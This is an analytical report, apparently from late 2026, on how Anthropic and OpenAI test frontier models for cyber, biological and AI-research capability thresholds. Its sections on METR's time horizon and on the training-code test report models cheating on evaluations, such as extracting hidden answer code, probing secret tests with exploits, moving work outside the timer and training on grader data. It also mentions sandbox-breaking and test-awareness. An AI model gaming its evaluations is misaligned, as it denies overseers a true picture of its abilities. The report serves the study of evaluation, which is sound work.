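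Astra might not have reached Tier 2 in September. Irregular found that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection. Zero Energy later made a stronger case that the Astra models can run a complete operation, but nobody was defending the network in that test, so it could not test adaptive persistence.

Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about where the threshold lies. Some of it could be about what the models can do, because the two companies ran different tests. Giving both models the same hardened browser and tools and 41 hours would be a much better comparison than their benchmark scores.

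OpenAI's decision is better supported because Astra did something very close to what the first condition describes, at least on two products. A mistaken Critical rating would also have done less harm than a missed one. Anthropic's decision is plausible under its stricter wording, but when exploit scores are near the maximum, it is hard to tell a model just below Tier 2 from one that has passed it.

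The two ratings led to fairly similar releases. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the model. The public gets Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards and passes some requests to the older Opus 4.8. The difference in ratings matters more before release, because OpenAI's safeguards during development apply to a Critical model even if the company never plans to release it. A developer that limits access only at release is still exposed to what the model might do during training and testing, as OpenAI learned when its models broke into Hugging Face in July.

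## Biology: from laboratory troubleshooting questions to trials with people

Testers can check whether a cyberattack works by running it on a copy of the target. Biology has no safe equivalent, and people have to do much of the work by hand. Developers therefore ask models questions about laboratory work and, more rarely, study what people can do with a model's help.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds in this field. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds make much the same distinction between known and novel weapons. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model could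 also reach Critical by running the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help.

Novices and trained teams get stuck at different points. A novice with good instructions may still fail because he can't work out why a step went wrong. Trained biologists can usually do that, but may have nobody who can tell a promising new idea from a hopeless one. A model could therefore help one group a lot and the other only a little.

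### What troubleshooting questions measure

Experiments often fail for reasons that the written instructions don't mention, and experienced researchers learn to recognise the causes. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model has this kind of practical knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for an AI model called Beam, virology experts developed and reviewed the questions. The questions cover methods and troubleshooting that could be used for harm as well as research, but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

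The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two similar tests. The Human Pathogens Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a high priority. ProtocolQA has 82 multiple-choice questions based on published laboratory instructions. The question writers introduced errors by changing or removing a step, and the model has to use the bad result to work out which step to correct.

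Low scores on these tests are easier to interpret than high ones. Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, did no better on ProtocolQA than open models of similar ability, so on this evidence its release gave novices little they couldn't already get elsewhere. Beam was among the best models on the VCT, but its developers claim only that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

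A high VCT score is hard to interpret because the questions come from experts, who know that something has gone wrong, which details matter and what to call them. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it and then carry out the advice, but the VCT measures only whether the model answers correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice describes a problem well enough 40% of the time, the model then gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the novice carries it out correctly half the time. The help would then work in 16% of cases, and a perfect model would raise that only to 20%.

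Images make the difference larger, because the test supplies the right picture with the question, while a novice in the lab has to think of taking it. In the version of the VCT that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, 172 of the 279 questions require an image.

### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers biology tests including knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and trials that measured uplift. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave novices enough help to require ASL-3, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

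OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use other software by itself. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had to decide with very little evidence from real laboratories. The few public studies of hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants.

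### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial that was under way that summer. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off. They included the Opus 4 series, which Anthropic had just put under stricter safeguards.

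The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless substitute. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. Participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

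The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be without them.

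The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, an odds ratio of 2.9. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which is about the effect they had assumed, and a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

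Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks as a sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At that ratio, access to a model would raise a novice's chance of finishing from the internet group's 6.6% to 8.7%, with an interval from 4.5% to 15.5%.

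There was better evidence that models helped with intermediate steps. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. These are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gives up early also misses all the later steps. An analysis based on how far each person got puts the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

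In the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but became significant (p = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested four tasks separately. Even if models made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be almost one in five.

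### Why the trial doesn't settle what the benchmarks mean

By 2025, models were outperforming experts on troubleshooting benchmarks. The trial is evidence that a novice with such a model still does worse than a novice with an expert at his side, since a good supervisor would presumably have got far more than 5% of the participants to the end. But the developer's threshold is lower than that. It depends on whether the model helps "meaningfully", and the trial can't exclude a doubling of novices' chances.

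The trial may also have underestimated what the models could do for a determined user. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. The researchers suggest that good results may require more prompting skill than the participants had.

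Some of the failures came from the models, which often produced errors on a core task that required computer analysis. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to request the wrong ones.

In other ways, the trial was easier than the real task. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through from start to finish. So a large benefit in the trial would not have proved that novices could do the whole job.

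So Anthropic could not have used the trial to determine whether its precaution with Opus 4 was necessary. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They received some industry funding from the Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### What has changed in the models

The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. The models have improved most clearly at computational work. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, matched or beat experienced people when given protein design tools and no human help, and found strong candidates for 9 of 14 targets. Anthropic also said that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred the model's molecular biology hypotheses to those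 of its Opus models about 80% of the time.

A model like this would probably make fewer of the errors that held people back in the trial's computational task. It is much less clear whether the model would help with the manual work or with noticing that something looks wrong. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and a 2026 model would be the best way to find out.

Without waiting for that, Anthropic considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by April 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment of Mythos Preview. The model's specific advice could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic has since treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so the open question is whether they have reached CB-2.

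### Five models below CB-2

Anthropic decided that none of the following models had reached CB-2:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Notable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | General biologists with the model beat specialists |
| Opus 5 | July | Slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Lacked expert-level ideas and judgement |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Did work worth 8.4 working days |
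| Mythos 5.2 | November | Did work worth 15 working days, but with low feasibility |

Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgement than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In one planning exercise, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists.

These findings came close to meeting the definition of CB-2 in force in April, which required that a model be able to "significantly help" people who wanted to make such weapons. Anthropic's example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic could still say that Mythos 5 fell short, because the company had found significant help only for well-resourced groups, but the decision then depended on the difference between "moderately" and "well" resourced.

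Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. In September, the Mythos 5.1 system card described CB-2 as functionally replacing rare expert talent. If a model halves the time a brilliant specialist needs for his work, it has helped his team significantly but has not replaced him, and a team without such a specialist may be no closer to success.

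The new description names the bottleneck step, so testers know what to look for. It also sets a higher bar. Anthropic adopted it two months after finding significant uplift in Mythos 5, so it should explain which of its earlier results would have counted under the new wording.

Opus 5 showed that a virology score might be weak evidence of whether a model has reached CB-2. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz noted that it looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, which he thought made sense if virology was mostly a series of separate steps. Anthropic nevertheless considered Opus 5 the weaker model because it wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated its solutions.

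Anthropic's safeguards depend on this distinction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers it instead. Opus 5 had outscored Mythos 5 in virology, so this arrangement would be odd if virology scores measured the danger well. Anthropic must believe that the larger models are more dangerous in ways the scores miss, or that Opus 5's own safeguards are enough.

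For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty". It relied mostly on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two could noticeably change the result. Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the model's biological or chemical abilities, although outsiders had tested it in other areas.

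One of the automated tests may also have failed to elicit the model's full ability. Human participants had two to three hours for a computational design task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which cost about $50. A specialist's time would cost several times as much. The model scored below the maximum, so a larger budget might have raised its score.

### 15 working days and 3 out of 10

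Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write reports on two scenarios in about 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. For Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 working days. If 16 hours is two working days, the work went about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 and 4.2 times as fast with Opus 5.5.

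The graders also scored each report's feasibility out of ten. No report had scored more than 3, with this model or any earlier one.

The 15 days are evidence of significant help, which was the test for CB-2 in April. But a model that helps people write an infeasible plan faster hasn't replaced the expert who would have seen that the plan was infeasible. Under the September description, the low feasibility scores therefore matter more, and the near doubling in days isn't enough by itself for a model to meet the threshold.

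Estimates in working days are also a poor measure of progress between models. In the earlier planning exercise, the estimate for Mythos 5 was about 72 working days' worth of work in 16 hours, almost five times the figure for the newer Mythos 5.2. The newer model is very unlikely to have been that much worse. The scenarios, graders or teams probably differed, so only figures from the same exercise are worth comparing.

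Most participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other). But people are not very good at judging how much a model helps them. In the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while the people who had models became less convinced. Anthropic could check the participants' estimates by giving some teams the same 16 hours with no model or an older one.

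A team of specialists in the subject of one scenario wrote the report with the highest overall score. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the model doesn't replace expertise. However, one report is weak evidence, and the exercise with Mythos 5 had favoured the general biologists.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains, as he does about the cybersecurity tier, that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. A feasibility score of 5 might be enough, or the reports might have to score 8 several times. Without a number set in advance, no score from the graders can show that the decision was wrong.

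### When one weakness is enough

Anthropic's case against CB-2 depends on weaknesses that have persisted from model to model. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and at telling which technical details mattered. It overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were, and it cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

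If CB-2 means replacing a rare expert, it is reasonable to treat such weaknesses as disqualifying. A team hires an expert largely for judgement, and it can't make up for bad judgement by reading more papers. But a weakness is disqualifying only if it is real, users can't make up for it, and they can't succeed by trying repeatedly. The same conditions apply to ruling out a cyberattack because of a failed step.

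We can't be sure the weakness is real. The teams reported significant operational problems that may have come from the software around the model instead of the model. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

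A capable biologist who couldn't have had the idea himself might still recognise an irrelevant citation or an exaggerated claim. The model and the biologist could then replace the rare expert together, even if neither could alone.

Trying again after a failed experiment is still expensive in biology. If experiments became cheap, poor judgement about which ideas will work would be much less reassuring, because a team could test more of them. If 3% of a model's ideas would work and the team can't tell which, testing 20 independent ideas instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 3% to 46%.

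The rule also gives little warning. Its result stays the same as long as one disqualifying weakness remains, however much the model improves at everything else. When that weakness disappears, perhaps in a single release, all the other improvements become useful at once. Mowshowitz worries about such a step change and doubts that Anthropic's method would detect it in advance. Tracking the weakness itself would help. For example, a rise in the average feasibility score from 1 to 2.5 over five models would be a warning, even if no report from any of them scored above 3.

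Every model has weaknesses, and a developer with a model to release has a reason to keep finding new ones and to consider them important. Anthropic could guard against this by deciding before it tests a model which weaknesses would rule out CB-2, and by accepting that the model has reached CB-2 if it shows none of them.

Anthropic doesn't treat the CB-2 decision as proof of safety. In August it rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty, according to a summary by the investment platform Webull. It also disclosed that models had once run without the required biological safeguards, though it found no evidence of misuse.

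### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has begun to test judgement and originality more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three new tests, all of which the company calls exploratory.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the results of experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have seen them in training. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. Researchers could use a model that did this well to decide which ideas are worth testing, and Mythos 5.2 was bad at something similar.

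But the test is very small. If we treat it as 21 yes-or-no questions with even odds, a model would have to get 15 right for us to be reasonably confident it wasn't guessing. Even then, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 89%. The results may also be clustered by academic, as the Firefox runs were by flaw. And if most of the hypotheses turned out to be right, a model could score well just by usually predicting that they would.

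EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent computational methods for making predictions in biology. OpenAI measures how accurate each method is on data the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately, so a model can't do well with an original but useless idea or with a standard method that works. OpenAI regards the combination as a proxy for the creativity that might lead to unexpected threats. The proxy is rather distant, because a computer can check a prediction method within minutes, whereas an idea for the laboratory may take months to check.

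OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This agrees with what Anthropic found in its own models. But the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge who is just starting to look. A trained team is more likely to develop a novel weapon and would ask better questions, and the exercise gives little idea of what answers it would get.

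The third test, by Sequitur Research, covers the laboratory work itself, in a simulation of a well-equipped facility. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without further human guidance once it had started.

This simulation is the closest of OpenAI's tests to an end-to-end task, and it is relevant to the part of the Critical level that concerns work without human help. It could also show whether models will make retries easier. But it includes only the failures its designers thought of, and novices in the Boston trial ran into difficulties that were greater than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for the test, so it has not specified what score would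 be a sign of concerning uplift.

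## AI research tasks: faster training code and long software jobs

A model's ability to do AI research is in some ways easier to test than its ability to help make biological weapons. Most of the work happens on a computer, developers can test the model on real tasks, and they employ experts to compare it with. But automatic grading requires someone to decide in advance what counts as a good result, which is often the hard part of research.

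### Training code that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

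The 52-fold speedup measures how fast the code runs, not how fast Claude works. If the original code took 52 minutes to run, the skilled person's version would take 13 minutes and Mythos Preview's would take one minute. Opus 4.6 had already reached a 34-fold speedup, which would reduce the run to about a minute and a half.

The number also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. If engineers have already optimised the code until only 20% of its running time is waste, no model can make it more than 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative because they all start from the same code. The comparison with people is less complete because it covers what a skilled person achieves in a working day but not in a month.

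Even a real 52-fold gain in one part of research would speed up the whole by much less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall effect:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If training code is 10% of the work and becomes instant, the other 90% still takes as long as before, so the work as a whole gets about 11% faster (1 / 0.9 = 1.11).

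| Share of the work | That share 4× as fast | 52× as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08× | 1.11× | 1.11× |
| 50% | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 90% | 3.1× | 8.5× | 10× |

When the share is 10%, going from the skilled person's result to Mythos Preview's adds less than three percentage points. Anthropic has run into the same limit. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and human review of that code has become a new bottleneck.

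The law applies only if people keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments took much less time, researchers would probably run more of them and might gain more than 11%. Someone would still have to decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

### Tests that stopped ruling anything out

The training-code task belongs to a set of research tasks that Anthropic once used to rule out its threshold for automated research. For each task, Anthropic estimated how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives these results:

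| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up code for graphics chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | under 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up training code | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
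| Write a compiler for a new language (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Mythos Preview missed only the 40-hour level on the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provide evidence that a model is below the threshold. It still reports the results so that people can compare models, but doesn't use them to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. For Mythos Preview, it based that decision mainly on its experience of working with the model.

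The training-code score has no maximum, so it can still distinguish between models. It can no longer rule out that they are able to accelerate research, because they have passed the threshold of a 4-times speed-up. Opus 4 was below that threshold in May 2025, and by November Opus 4.5 had reached four times the threshold. Anthropic could have set a higher one, but nobody knows how large a speed-up on this code would show that a model has that ability.

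The progress measured in the table also depends heavily on the choice of task. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the training-code score doubled, but results got worse on three of the other four tasks. Elicitation mattered at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 made the graphics-chip code 427 times as fast with an experimental scaffold, while Mythos Preview made it 399 times as fast with the standard one.

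In July 2026, Mowshowitz complained that the autonomy tests in the Opus 5 system card were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of Anthropic fixing this. By November, Anthropic had harder tasks. The system card for Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that the model nearly saturates an internal long task on which earlier models solved "around half to three quarters". If "nearly saturates" means 95%, the odds of success rose 6-fold to 19-fold. That is a large improvement, but the task can measure little further progress.

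Mythos 5.2 also solves "a clear majority" of the tasks in a benchmark of unpublished academic research, each representing about a month of work. Because the research is unpublished, the model is much less likely to have seen the answers in training. But calling a task solved implies that the graders had an answer or a standard to compare the model's work with, which a researcher starting on a new question doesn't have.

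METR tested an early version of the model and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. The early version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and it matters more for this threshold because the research it could speed up happens inside the company.

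### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures all tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs, so each task doesn't need its own pass mark. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. METR runs the AI being tested on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of its success rate against human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

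If a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks, its time horizon is eight hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), so the model may need only minutes for an eight-hour task.

The curve needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point, and METR has few long ones. It estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no precise figures above 16 hours.

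*Over eight months of progress in two* infers from other tests that Mythos Preview's horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, since the model reached Anthropic's 40-hour level on two tasks out of three. But two passes in three are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Those tasks also suit a model unusually well, because a model can try hundreds of versions of some code and keep the fastest.

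### 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, because the model often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests would check. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

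METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4 times as long |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 26 times as long |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | over 100 times as long |

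The last column uses METR's November 2025 estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The comparison is rough because METR has since revised its tasks, but the revision matters much less than the scoring rule. Changing the rule moves the result from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is more than four and a half doublings. At the current pace, which Anthropic puts at one doubling every four months, that difference is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress.

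Whether cheating counts as success also changes the order of the models. By METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, it is far ahead of both. Even by the usual rule, its confidence interval overlaps so much with Mythos Preview's that we can't tell which model is better.

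Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rate suggests a horizon below 16 hours, and the other two suggest one above it. If the model had not cheated, its success rate could have been anything from 30% to 80%.

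Leaving out attempts where a model cheated can make it look too capable, because it may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do. In METR's case, leaving out those attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring how useful a model is, because a researcher who asks for faster code and gets a trick that produces a false timing has gained nothing. But a capability threshold is about what the model could do, and a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to solve the task properly. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Closing the loopholes, rewording the instructions and rerunning the tasks would therefore be better than any of the three rules.

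METR considers none of its three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is a sensible fallback when a measurement fails, but developers can't use it to detect a model that has jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case they most need to know about.

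The time horizon had been far more useful seven months earlier. The upper end of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 350 minutes, less than one working day, which supported METR's view that the model posed little risk of automating AI research.

### Cheating on the training code

Mythos Preview also cheated on Anthropic's training-code test. It moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only the lookup of a finished answer. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader used and trained its forecasting model on them.

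Anthropic excluded the attempts it had flagged for problems like these, and people checked all the attempts with the highest scores. One undetected trick could greatly inflate the average. For example, nine legitimate attempts with a 50-fold speed-up and one fake with a 10,000-fold speed-up would average 1,045-fold. Excluding the fake gives an average of 50, and counting it as no speed-up gives 45, so the choice between those two rules hardly matters here, unlike in METR's test.

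A model can also inflate a score without breaking a rule. When a user at Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to optimise some code, the model finished the job and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in the hope of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. A good researcher would have recognised the 1.4% gain as noise, but a test that keeps the best time would have counted it as an improvement.

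### Research without a score

Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole research project, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

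Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when data no longer resemble what a model for tables expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

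The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised 9 of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, who had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals for detecting changed data, failed, and argued that no such signal existed. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems, including many that the authors later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and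 both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

A better scaffold might have helped, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. That agent had the opposite budget problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were still too small and contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some core team members were also already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. The authors had spent months on their questions, and nobody checked whether a human researcher could have written an acceptable paper in six days. That would matter more if the agents had run out of time and money, but they stopped early with poor papers.

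The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 solves most month-long research tasks. One reason may be that Mythos 5.2 is newer and stronger. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do AI research. Another likely reason is the grading. In an outside test on an unpublished machine learning task with clear, fast feedback, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Even there, the testers reported that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

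### The steps nobody has tested

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

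These moments favour the model because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's decisions were mistakes like these, a model with this rate and the earlier one would do better than the researcher on about 31% of all decisions. The test still shows progress between models, but it doesn't show that a model could take over the researcher's decisions.

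Each decision in this test is also small, whereas a researcher has to know when to give up on a whole approach. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do this. The only evidence we have about this step is a few runs on two questions, far too few to measure how much one model differs from the next.

Models' ability to choose a research question is almost entirely untested. People chose the question in Anthropic's project on weak supervision, in the two NeurIPS experiments and in every task with an automatic score. These tests also don't show whether a model can predict which results from small experiments will hold in a full-size model. Developers need such predictions before they spend heavily on a training run.

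These steps may matter less than they seem. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Kirgis and colleagues concede that open-ended research might not be on the critical path. If people spent 5% of their time setting the direction and AI made the rest instant, Amdahl's law implies that the work would go 20 times faster, even if the models' judgement didn't improve. But experiments still need computing power, so a company that runs 20 times as many has to choose them well.

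A developer could test this choice by giving a model a hundred old research proposals that the developer had funded and tried but never published, and asking which ones had worked. OpenAI's Bio-Probe does something similar with 21 unpublished results in biology, and a large AI company should have far more of its own.

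## Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress and OpenAI's for self-improvement

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its research tasks to show that a model was below its threshold for automated research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk as low in August, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Three months later, Anthropic released a model that it said did not meet the threshold, and the next day it told investors that it had met the threshold.

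### Two ways to meet the threshold

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic meets its policy's threshold if it has a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A doubling means "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at ...".

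Anthropic compares the pace of AI progress with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace just by hiring more people or buying more chips would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

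The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before it has measured a doubling. Benchmarks test finished models, so by the time scores show faster progress, the research that produced those models is already done.

### Why no single task can settle it

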